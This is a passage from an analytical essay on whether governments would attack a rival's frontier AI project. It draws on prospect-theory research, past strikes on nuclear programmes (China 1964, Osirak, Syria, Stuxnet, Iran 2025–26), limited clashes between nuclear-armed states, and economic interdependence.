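The best-known case studies are by Rose McDermott, who applied the theory to four American decisions in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). One was President Carter's attempt in April 1980 to rescue the American hostages in Tehran. By then Iran had held them for more than five months, and Carter's standing at home and his country's abroad had both suffered. McDermott argues that he saw himself as deep in losses and chose a very risky mission because it could restore his earlier position. The mission failed and eight servicemen died. She interprets Eisenhower's refusal to back Britain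 and France at Suez in 1956 as a cautious choice by a president who thought things were going well.

Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Balancing Risks* (2004) is closer to the AI case because it deals with great powers that fear decline. He argues that leaders start risky interventions in distant regions, and persist with failing ones, mainly to avoid losing power or status. His cases include Japan's decisions in 1940 and 1941, which ended in war with a much stronger United States. In his account, leaders can measure gains and losses from the position they have or from the one they expect to hold, as the leading power does in the third row of the table.

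Critics object that historians can assign the reference point after the fact. Once we know that Carter chose a risky option, it is easy to find something he thought he was losing. Defenders reply that careful researchers use records made before the decision to work out how the leader saw his situation, and judge each option's risk by the spread of its possible results, not by how it turned out. This makes the case studies more trustworthy, but a target can't use the same method during a crisis because it can't see the other side's records.

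A more basic difficulty is that desperate leaders may gamble because they expect the gamble to turn out better on average than the safe choice. Carter might have attempted the rescue for this reason if he thought that negotiation was hopeless and that the rescue had a fair chance. Prospect theory makes a distinct prediction only when the gamble is worse on average, and historical records rarely contain probabilities precise enough to show that.

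### Experiments with politicians

Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher sets the probabilities. The usual test, the "Asian disease" problem, concerns an outbreak that is expected to kill 600 people. In the gain version, participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. In the loss version, the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance that everyone dies.

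A team led by the political scientist Peter Loewen gave this problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Israel and Canada, according to Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers*. The table shows the share who chose the gamble.

| Country | Loss wording | Gain wording | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium | 82% | 40% | 42 points |
| Israel | 68% | 53% | 15 points |
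| Canada | 79% | 34% | 45 points |

These effects are large, though each country's figures come from a small group. If anything, the wording had less influence on the 515 Canadian citizens who answered the same problem.

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, also tested incumbents in these three countries, so their results may overlap with those in the table. They found politicians at least as prone as other people to common decision-making errors, including strong framing effects. Politicians were more inclined than others to persist with a policy because they had already spent money on it, which would make a government reluctant to abandon an expensive AI project under threat. They were also more attached to whatever option the researchers presented as the status quo. This might restrain a leader who is considering a strike, if he sees peace as the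 status quo.

Other experiments suggest a weaker effect. *How politicians make decisions under risk* reports that politicians violated expected utility theory, the standard model of rational choice, but were less inclined than students to gamble when facing losses. That is a reason not to apply the formula from the 25 graduate students directly to a head of government. In *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians across the United States, whose responses again changed depending on whether the options were worded as gains or losses.

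Results from members of parliament and local politicians are an uncertain guide to what a president and his generals would decide together. These politicians don't order missile strikes, and the people who do would also have military advisers, who might take different risks from legislators.

### Groups and higher stakes

A leader would normally discuss an attack on a rival's AI project with advisers before deciding, and they might correct each other's mistakes. Levy (1997), in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, wrote that researchers still had to develop and test the link between individual and collective choices.

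*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as susceptible as individuals to risk-seeking over losses and to two other biases linked to hawkish policy. Neither putting one person in charge nor letting members decide as equals significantly reduced the biases, and more diverse groups did about as badly. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call?* (2022), Kertzer suggested that Vladimir Putin might take bigger military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected, and that group deliberation probably wouldn't prevent this.

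This is a good answer to the claim that groups cancel out individual biases, but it is weaker evidence about a particular cabinet. Its members may have careers at stake, and may have spent years learning to tell the leader what he wants to hear, or to stop him.

The other common objection is that laboratory stakes are trivial. Tversky and Kahneman reply that real payments make little difference. They cite the economist Colin Camerer's study of several hundred people, in which those who actually played a gamble gave essentially the same answers as those who did not. They also cite a study in which oil executives considered large but hypothetical gains and losses and showed the same pattern as the students.

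None of this comes close to nuclear war, and the size of the loss affects the result. In the worked example, the leader gambles because the second 50 hurts less than the first. That may be true of dollars, but a leader might well think a war that killed tens of millions was far more than twice as bad as living under another country's dominance. If the loss from war in the example rises from 100 to 110, the value of the strike falls to about −73.2 and he accepts the certain loss. With decision weights, he holds back once the loss from war reaches about 119. So fear of loss could tip a leader already close to striking, but on these numbers it could not persuade one who thought a war would be several times worse than losing the AI contest.

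### AI scenarios

No known published experiment has tested prospect theory on a decision to attack a rival's AI project. A simple experiment could give two groups of officials the same intelligence about a rival's progress and the same options, but tell one group that their country was about to lose its position and the other that it might miss an opportunity to improve it. If the first group chose to strike more often, that would be direct evidence that framing affects this decision. A second experiment could ask officials from a leading power whether they would halt a project under threat, and vary how long their country had held the lead. This would test whether a state becomes harder to stop once its leaders are used to being ahead.

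## Past attacks on rivals' weapons programmes

Since the Second World War, governments have repeatedly considered whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme. Like a frontier AI project, a nuclear programme needs large, expensive sites and can frighten rivals long before it is finished. These cases therefore give some idea of when leaders order such attacks, what holds them back, and how long an attack delays a programme.

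### How often states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the years from 1941 to 2000. It counts a case as an attack if a state used force against facilities linked to a nuclear weapons programme in order to delay development of the bomb. It also includes cases in which a government seriously considered attacking but did not, so that the data would not leave out leaders who held back.

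Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in states without nuclear weapons. All but a handful took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft hit Iraqi sites in 1991.

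Governments have dropped plans to attack at least as often as they have attacked in peacetime. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Pakistan considered hitting Indian sites in 1984, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help to attack a South African plant. Historians have probably not found every abandoned plan, so the share of plans that led to an attack may be even lower.

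An attack is more likely if the target has a history of violent conflict with the attacker or has an authoritarian government. In Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical model, the coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. Another team reran the calculation with the original data and got the same result, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the judgements about which cases to count.

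Judged by past conflict and regime type, an American attack on a Chinese project looks more likely than the reverse. The two countries fought each other in Korea, and every non-nuclear state attacked in Fuhrmann's survey was undemocratic. But these patterns come from targets without nuclear weapons, so they are a weak guide to China or the United States today.

### Why the United States left China's bomb alone

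President Kennedy dreaded a Chinese nuclear test. One adviser recalled that he thought it might be the worst event of the 1960s, and another official heard him muse about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed this as talk, but *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows from declassified files that officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks, discussed sabotage with Taiwan, and asked the Soviet Union to join in.

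Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, wrote the most thorough analysis. In the terms of the strike inequality, he argued that both L (the loss from leaving the programme alone) and d (the share of the danger that a strike would remove) were small. He thought China's bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China and China could not hit back at American territory. He also judged that Chinese leaders were cautious and mainly wanted to deter an attack on themselves.

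In April 1964 Johnson examined four ways of attacking:

- An American air raid would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan's air force was too weak to do the job itself.
- The United States had no suitable agents in China for a ground attack.
- A 100-man sabotage team from Taiwan could do great damage, but not destroy a facility completely.

Even a successful attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Washington couldn't be sure it had found all the sites.

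This last worry was justified. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and in August 1964 they predicted no test before the end of the year. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. Johnson had thought saboteurs might conceivably destroy the plant at Baotou, but the enriched uranium came from Lanzhou, which he believed was unfinished. A government planning to attack an AI project could make a similar mistake if it watched the largest training runs while the important advance came from another method or laboratory.

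President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided on 15 September that letting China's nuclear test happen was better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he agreed. He wanted to avoid a war with China and faced an election in November. His advisers remained open to acting with the Soviets, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy, in effect, that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted.

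Officials also argued briefly about making a threat. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, suggested that the secretary of state use a speech to hint at preventive action. Robert Johnson objected that this would help China prepare for an attack, alarm other countries, and give Beijing a justification for its bomb. A threat against an AI project would likewise give the developer time to prepare.

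Kennedy's fears did not come true, and China was a fairly cautious nuclear power. That supports Johnson's judgement, though nobody could have been sure in 1964 how China would behave. George Rathjens, a government arms-control official, thought Johnson had underestimated the danger and given too little weight to the chance that an attack would discourage other countries from building bombs.

### The Soviet soundings of 1969

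By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal and was fighting Soviet troops along their border. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Documents in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) show that American officials disagreed about what he meant. The State Department called the question a "curiosity" and put the chance of an attack at less than fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, thought the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

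China dismissed Soviet nuclear threats in the spring of 1969. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), it began to believe them after 27 August, when the CIA director told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments about a possible strike. Chinese leaders probably reasoned that the Soviets would not consult others unless they were serious. A few weeks later China agreed to the border talks it had been refusing, which Gerson considers a rare success for nuclear compellence.

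Soviet leaders may have been bluffing about attacking China in 1969. Burr leaves open whether their soundings were a campaign of intimidation, a test of American reactions to real plans, or both. FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* describes American intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike, but this does not mean they were close to ordering one. They had good reasons not to attack. State Department specialists thought an attack could not permanently remove the Chinese threat, and Premier Zhou Enlai had let it be known that China would respond with a war without boundaries. Gerson finds that China relied mainly on its huge army to deter a Soviet attack, because it had little confidence in its few nuclear weapons.

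A state trying to make a threat against an AI project believable might ask its allies how they would respond to a strike, and let the target find out. But it could not control how frightened the target became. By October 1969, Chinese leaders suspected that border talks with the Soviet Union were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. Mao left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert. The Soviet threat also achieved much less than MAIM would require, since it got China to negotiate but did not stop its weapons programme.

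### Iraq, Syria and Stuxnet

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and there would have been "another Holocaust". Begin thought the danger was extreme because Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. He also thought a single raid could remove much of that danger because Osirak was the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear programme. He wanted to act before the reactor held fuel that a bombing could scatter over Baghdad.

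Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Scholars disagree about how much time it gained. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and that the attack pushed Saddam into a secret and much more determined effort to build them. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, some nuclear sites escaped because American planners didn't know they existed. A strike on an AI project could similarly push a government to move scattered commercial work into a secret military programme.

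In 2007 Israel found that Syria was building a reactor with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush believed that American aircraft could easily do so, but he refused because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback". American intelligence agencies were sure that the building was a reactor but not that Syria had a weapons programme. Olmert considered the reactor a threat to Israel's existence and ordered an Israeli strike that September.

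Israel's attack on Syria's reactor probably had a more lasting benefit for the attacker than any other attack described here, because Syria bulldozed the ruins and never rebuilt the reactor. Israel did not publicly admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president to avoid retaliating. Few governments protested. Neither Iraq nor Syria was close to having a bomb when Israel struck, and each had one main site to destroy. Attacking early worked better, but it meant acting on weaker evidence.

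The Stuxnet worm gave Washington an alternative to bombing Iran. It changed the speed of the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz while showing operators normal readings. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted making it. The journalist David Sanger reported in *Confront and Conceal* (2012) that American officials also hoped it would persuade Israel not to launch an air strike. Some officials estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by eighteen months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran replaced the broken machines and that its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

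### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks and warning of military action if they failed. He allowed about two months for a deal. Iran negotiated but would not give up uranium enrichment. Israel attacked on 13 June, just after that period ended, and on 22 June American bombers and a submarine struck Iran's three main nuclear sites.

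American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and Trump publicly said they were wrong. This weakens the argument that leaders will wait for overwhelming evidence before attacking an AI project, because a president can act on his own view of the danger. The attack also looked less risky than it would have a few years earlier, since Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah.

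A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving advance warning, and a ceasefire followed the next day. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which made what remained of the programme harder to monitor. The inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

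Trump carried out his threat, but it had failed to make Iran give up enrichment. Perhaps Iran's leaders thought that he was bluffing or that the talks would continue. Or they may have believed him and decided that giving in would be worse than being attacked. A more credible threat would have solved the problem only if they had not expected an attack.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, and killed Khamenei. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). Killing a country's leader goes far beyond attacking its weapons programme, so this retaliation is a poor guide to how a state would respond to a limited strike on a data centre. But the return to war suggests that the attackers did not consider the 2025 strikes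 sufficient.

### Data centres in the Gulf

Amazon said that Iranian drones hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, and that one landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*). The Revolutionary Guard reportedly said that it chose the Bahrain site because of what Amazon hosts for the United States (The Daily Perspective, *Data Centres Become Targets as Digital Infrastructure Enters Middle East Conflict*, 2026).

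Iran's strikes on Amazon's cloud facilities damaged buildings and cut power. Amazon divides its cloud region in the Emirates into three zones so that the others can keep working if one fails, but the strikes took two offline. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports disruption to banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. It adds that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but that the military has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations.

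These attacks show that a government will order strikes on commercial computing during a war, and that drones can disable a data centre. They are weaker evidence for MAIM. Iran was already under attack and had just lost its leader, so it risked much less by escalating than a state at peace would. The attacks, like Iran's later threat against the Stargate site, were retaliation rather than an attempt to stop anyone from building AI. The Emirates and Bahrain also have no nuclear weapons of their own, though both have close ties to the United States, a nuclear power.

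### Targets with nuclear weapons

None of the targets in the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran described above could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. China couldn't have done so in 1964 either, although American officials worried that the Soviet Union might mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger war. Fuhrmann identifies four cases in which a state attacked the nuclear programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons, or some of its leaders wanted to.

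| Period | Would-be attacker | Target | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950s | United States | Soviet Union | Some prominent Americans called for a strike, but none followed |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Moscow considered a strike and did not order one |
| 1981 | Libya | Israel | Libya wanted to raid Dimona, but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping |
| 1991 | Iraq | Israel | Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the Gulf War and missed |

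No state in Fuhrmann's survey bombed a nuclear-armed state's weapons programme in peacetime. Only Iraq attacked one at all, and it was already losing a war against an American-led coalition. Ukraine, also at war, took a similar risk in June 2025 when its drones destroyed Russian bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons, although these were part of Russia's existing forces and not a development programme.

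In 1969 the Soviet Union held back from attacking China's nuclear programme, even though it was far stronger than China, which had tested its first bomb only five years before. China now has several hundred warheads and missiles that can reach American cities, so this case is a reason to doubt that American or Chinese leaders would order missile strikes on each other's data centres.

But leaders may be more tempted to attack a rival's AI project than past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest. Once a rival has the bomb, attacking its nuclear programme is more dangerous and can prevent less. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival's AI project is just as dangerous, but it could still prevent all of the harm if the feared technology doesn't exist yet. A leader might therefore have a stronger reason to strike a Chinese AI project today than the Soviets had to strike China's nuclear sites in 1969.

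The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014, when North Korea already had nuclear weapons. It is unclear how many launch failures the attacks caused, but they did not lead to war. If the report is right, an American president has already sabotaged a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme in peacetime, which makes sabotage of a Chinese AI project easier to believe than a missile strike on one.

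## Limited fighting between nuclear-armed states

Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly at least five times since 1969, and none of the clashes led to nuclear war. A leader considering bombing a data centre in China or the United States might conclude that the fighting would stay limited. That depends on whether the conditions that kept the earlier clashes small would also apply to such an attack.

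### The stability-instability paradox

If two states can destroy each other, neither has a reason to start an all-out nuclear war. If both are confident of this, small attacks may become safer because they seem unlikely to lead to all-out war. This is the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965. Writers on the subject routinely cite him, but according to a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), he added that "one could argue precisely the opposite".

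The opposite argument is that nuclear weapons make even small attacks dangerous, because nobody can be sure how far the fighting will escalate. The two arguments imply different values of e, the chance in the strike inequality that a strike leads to a major war.

In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, S. Paul Kapur (2005) doubts that the paradox explains the violence in South Asia. India has the stronger army. If conventional war were unlikely to turn nuclear, Pakistan's nuclear weapons would do little to stop India from retaliating, so Pakistan should have been cautious. Instead, Pakistan or its proxies launched limited attacks, and India refused to respond in kind. The risk of nuclear escalation seems to have protected Pakistan. By the same reasoning, a state might bomb a rival's data centre because it expects fear of nuclear war to deter retaliation.

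### Clashes on disputed ground

On 2 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on Zhenbao, an uninhabited river island claimed by China and the Soviet Union, and ambushed a Soviet border patrol. Thirty-one Soviet guards died. Gerson finds that Mao intended a single limited attack to deter Soviet aggression, and that nuclear weapons seem to have had little influence on his decision.

Soviet leaders worried about what else China might do if it was willing to attack a much stronger power, and they did not take the attack as a defensive warning. On 15 March Soviet forces fought back with at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers and about 10,000 artillery rounds. Estimates of that day's casualties range from 60 to 140 for the Soviets and from 39 to 800 for the Chinese. Mao then reportedly told his forces to stop fighting, but in August Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers near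 the border with Kazakhstan.

Moscow alerted its rocket forces in the Far East for several days in March and broadcast warnings in Mandarin about its nuclear missiles. It also wanted to talk, but when Premier Alexei Kosygin telephoned Mao on 21 March, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Talks began only in October, after the Soviet soundings about striking China's nuclear sites. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), the two sides took more than a decade to reach a conclusive settlement. A state that destroyed one data centre as a warning could be misread in the same way.

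The Kargil war of 1999 fits the paradox better. Pakistani soldiers posing as Kashmiri fighters secretly crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain posts up to about 10 km into the Indian side. According to E-International Relations' *At The Brink of Nuclear War*, Pakistan believed that the two countries' nuclear arsenals would make both unwilling to risk escalation.

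India fought for more than two months to retake the heights and lost over 500 soldiers. Figures for Pakistani deaths range from about 400 to several thousand. Pakistan's foreign secretary hinted that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons. India ordered its aircraft not to cross the Line of Control. The war ended after Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, under pressure from President Clinton, agreed to withdraw Pakistan's forces.

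Tarapore (2023), in *Conditional restraint*, argues that the Kargil war is not a case of nuclear deterrence, even though India's restraint looks like evidence that nuclear weapons limit small wars. India also had a diplomatic reason to stay on its side of the Line of Control, since foreign governments were blaming Pakistan for the fighting.

In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley, on their disputed Himalayan border. Twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged four deaths. Nobody used a firearm, and most of the deaths came from blunt force, falls and hypothermia, according to *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), political scientist Christopher Clary's study of a later crisis. Neither government is known to have made a nuclear threat. Commanders negotiated a withdrawal from the valley within weeks, though the wider standoff lasted until a deal on patrols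 in October 2024. China and India had agreed years earlier not to use guns near the disputed border, but the United States and China have no comparable rule for attacks on each other's computing.

### Balakot, 2019

India has become more willing to retaliate. ORF America, a think tank, says that India did not respond militarily to the 2008 terrorist attack on Mumbai, sent ground troops against militant camps in 2016, and used aircraft in 2019.

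In 2019, after a bombing at Pulwama in Kashmir killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops, Indian aircraft attacked what India said was a training camp near Balakot, roughly 50 km beyond the Line of Control and outside disputed Kashmir. India called the raid "non-military" because it had not targeted Pakistan's armed forces. India claimed to have killed many militants, but Pakistan said there were no deaths, and satellite images showed little damage.

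Pakistan responded the next day by bombing open ground near Indian military posts, which it said it had deliberately missed. It also shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. Pakistan convened the National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, but returned the pilot two days later, and the crisis subsided. The only confirmed deaths in the air fighting came when India shot down its own helicopter by mistake, killing six airmen and a civilian. Both governments could claim success, and neither had destroyed anything of great value to the other.

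### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck nine sites it linked to militant groups, five in Pakistani-held Kashmir and four in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. One of the Punjab sites, at Bahawalpur, was about 100 km from the border. India had not hit targets so deep in Punjab since the 1971 war and had never before fired cruise missiles at Pakistan.

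India avoided Pakistani military targets and called its strikes "non-escalatory". The Stimson Center study interprets them more as a signal that nowhere in Pakistan was safe than as an attempt to weaken the militants directly. Pakistan had expected an attack and reduced the number of people at likely targets. India also left Pakistan's air defences alone on the first night. Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft, and India's restraint may have made this easier.

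Over the next two nights, by India's account, Pakistan sent waves of drones, and India replied with drone attacks on Pakistani radars. India said it was responding "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan publicly denied sending any drones, so to Pakistanis the Indian reply looked like new aggression. Secret sabotage of an AI project could lead to the same misunderstanding. If the saboteur denied responsibility and the victim retaliated, the saboteur's public would think the victim had started the fight.

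Early on 10 May India attacked at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. BusinessWorld reports that the base is just over a mile from the body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning, and quotes Clary warning that the attack may have seemed more dangerous than India intended. An official who visited the base the next day described damage to two roofs and a hangar, while an Indian officer said India had hit a command centre. That night Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time.

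The two governments still disagree about much of this.

| Question | India's account | Pakistan's account | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who died in the first strikes? | Over 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Large numbers of terrorists were probably not present |
| How many aircraft did India lose on 7 May? | Some, but it gave no number | Six | Signs of up to four crashes |
| Did Pakistan send drones on 7–9 May? | Yes, several hundred | No | Videos show Indian air defences firing |
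| Who escalated on 10 May? | Pakistan, with missile attacks after 1.40 a.m. | India, by hitting Nur Khan at about 3 a.m. Indian time | The order of events is unclear |
| What did Pakistan damage on 10 May? | Four sites, to a limited extent | Many air bases, seriously | Images show no clear major damage |

Fewer than 200 people seem to have died in total, more than 50 of them from firing near the Line of Control.

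Open nuclear signalling was lighter than in many earlier crises. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but three hours later the defence minister said none was scheduled. American officials were already alarmed on 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, because of intelligence they have not made public. Vice President Vance, who had just called the conflict "none of our business", telephoned Prime Minister Modi.

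Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to both sides, and the two militaries then agreed to a ceasefire over their hotline that afternoon. According to Grare (2025), in *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, the ceasefire broke down within hours but then held. President Trump said the United States had mediated it, while India insists the two countries settled it directly.

BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) suggests that India and Pakistan stopped fighting because of "mutual confidence", meaning that each side trusts the other not to force it to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear escalation. The lack of clear information may also have helped. Pakistan's leaders agreed to stop before they could have known how little damage their missiles had done, so they could believe that they had restored deterrence.

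### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Three weeks later, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, went further against a nuclear power. On 1 June 2025 it launched 117 drones from trucks near Russian air bases. Hired Russian drivers had taken the trucks there without knowing what they were carrying. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those. Ukraine reported no losses in the attack.

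Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons after an attack on military sites that would disrupt its nuclear response, but Russia did not use them. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that he would have to retaliate, and on 6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles at Kyiv and other cities, killing several people. Its defence ministry described the strikes as a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts".

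Russia was already bombarding Ukraine most nights, so it is hard to tell how much of the barrage was retaliation. For the same reason, attacking the bombers put Ukraine in less additional danger than a similar attack would put a country at peace.

### How a data centre compares

The table compares these cases with a missile strike on a frontier data centre in the United States or China.

| Case | On undisputed mainland? | Value to the target | Civilian-owned? | Could the damage be contained? | Already fighting? |
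| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhenbao, 1969 | No | Low, apart from prestige | No | Yes | Scuffles |
| Kargil, 1999 | No | Moderate, since the heights overlook a supply road | No | Yes | Shelling |
| Balakot, 2019 | Yes | Low | Alleged militant camp | Yes | Shelling |
| Galwan, 2020 | No | Low, apart from prestige | No | Yes | Border standoff |
| May 2025, militant sites | Some | Low militarily, high symbolically | Religious sites linked to militants | Mostly | Sporadic firing |
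| May 2025, air bases | Yes | High | No | Yes, runways were repairable | Yes |
| Russian bombers, 2025 | Yes | Very high | No | Yes, but Russia no longer builds most of these aircraft | Full-scale war |
| Frontier data centre | Yes | Potentially decisive | Usually | Physically perhaps, but not the effect on the AI race | Not in peacetime |

The Indian strikes on air bases and the Ukrainian attack on the bombers best support the idea of a limited strike. In both cases, a state used precise weapons to hit valuable sites deep inside a nuclear-armed country, which responded with only conventional weapons. They count against the view that any missile landing on a nuclear power's mainland will start a nuclear war.

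The border clashes are much weaker evidence of how a state would respond to an attack on a data centre. Soldiers died at Zhenbao and Galwan over land that neither side needed, and in each case both governments could stop fighting without giving up much. A superpower that believed its AI project would decide its future could not accept the loss of its main data centre so easily.

Civilian ownership of a data centre could make an attack on it seem either more or less restrained. India tried to show restraint by avoiding Pakistan's armed forces, and an attacker could likewise say that it had hit a company's building and not the military. But the attack would probably kill civilians, and if the data centre also served ordinary customers, it could take banks and hospitals offline. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf disrupted banking and payments.

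The purpose of the attack probably matters more. India's first strikes were a signal, which could succeed without destroying much, but a strike on an AI project fails unless it does lasting damage. The attacker would want to hit several sites and perhaps air defences, which India avoided on the first night. If the attack worked, the victim would face the kind of defeat that, in BASIC's account, India and Pakistan trust each other not to inflict.

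The United States also carried messages between India and Pakistan. Probably no government could do the same for Washington and Beijing during a missile exchange.

In every case where one state launched a surprise attack, the other hit back, usually within two weeks. A leader should therefore judge the risk of the whole exchange, not just of his first strike. In the earlier table, the convinced leader gained 35 from striking and lost 12, a loss based on a 10% chance of a major war. If that is the risk in each round of fighting and he expects four rounds, the chance of a major war is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. His expected loss then rises to about 36, which is more than his gain, so he would not strike.

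A strike adds less risk if the two countries are already fighting, for example over Taiwan. But MAIM only works if the threat is believable in peacetime, while the rival is still deciding whether to build.

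## Economic ties as a restraint on striking

A Chinese or American leader who bombed the other country's data centres would be attacking one of his own country's main trading partners. The lost business is one of the costs in the strike inequality. Political scientists have argued for decades about how much such losses restrain leaders, and whether the losses are even why trading partners might fight less.

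### Why losing trade may not prevent a war

The simplest argument is that war disrupts trade, so countries that trade more have more to lose by fighting. In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) object that the other side knows this and will demand more.

In their example, states A and B are in dispute over $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting would cost A $20 and B between nothing and $40, and only B knows its own cost. A offers B $30, which B accepts if its cost is at least the average of $20. If its cost is lower, B fights, so the chance of war is one half. Now suppose that peace also brings each state $10 from trade. B would accept $20 wherever it would have accepted $30 before, because the trade makes up the difference. A knows this and offers only $20, so the chance of war is still one half.

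This result depends on A always aiming its offer at the average opponent, which isn't A's best policy. A's expected payoff is highest when it offers $40, with or without trade. Without trade, a B whose cost is below $10 still fights, so the chance of war is one quarter. With trade, every possible B accepts $40, so the chance is zero. A no longer gains by making an offer that some opponents would reject, since a rejection would also end the trade. So the prospect of losing trade can prevent a war, though it won't always.

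In *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, Morrow (1999) argues that trade could make conflict more or less likely. Trade makes a state less willing to start a fight, but it also makes its opponent more willing to give in, which makes starting a dispute more tempting. An American president with a lot of trade to lose might be reluctant to strike a Chinese AI project but still tempted to threaten it, hoping China would give way to protect its exports. China would also consider what America stood to lose when deciding whether to believe the threat.

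Gartzke and his co-authors accept that lost trade can deter a state when fighting would cost more than the disputed thing is worth, but they expect this mainly in minor disputes. The leader most likely to consider striking a rival's AI development is one who thinks it threatens his country's survival, which makes the dispute a major one.

### Expected trade

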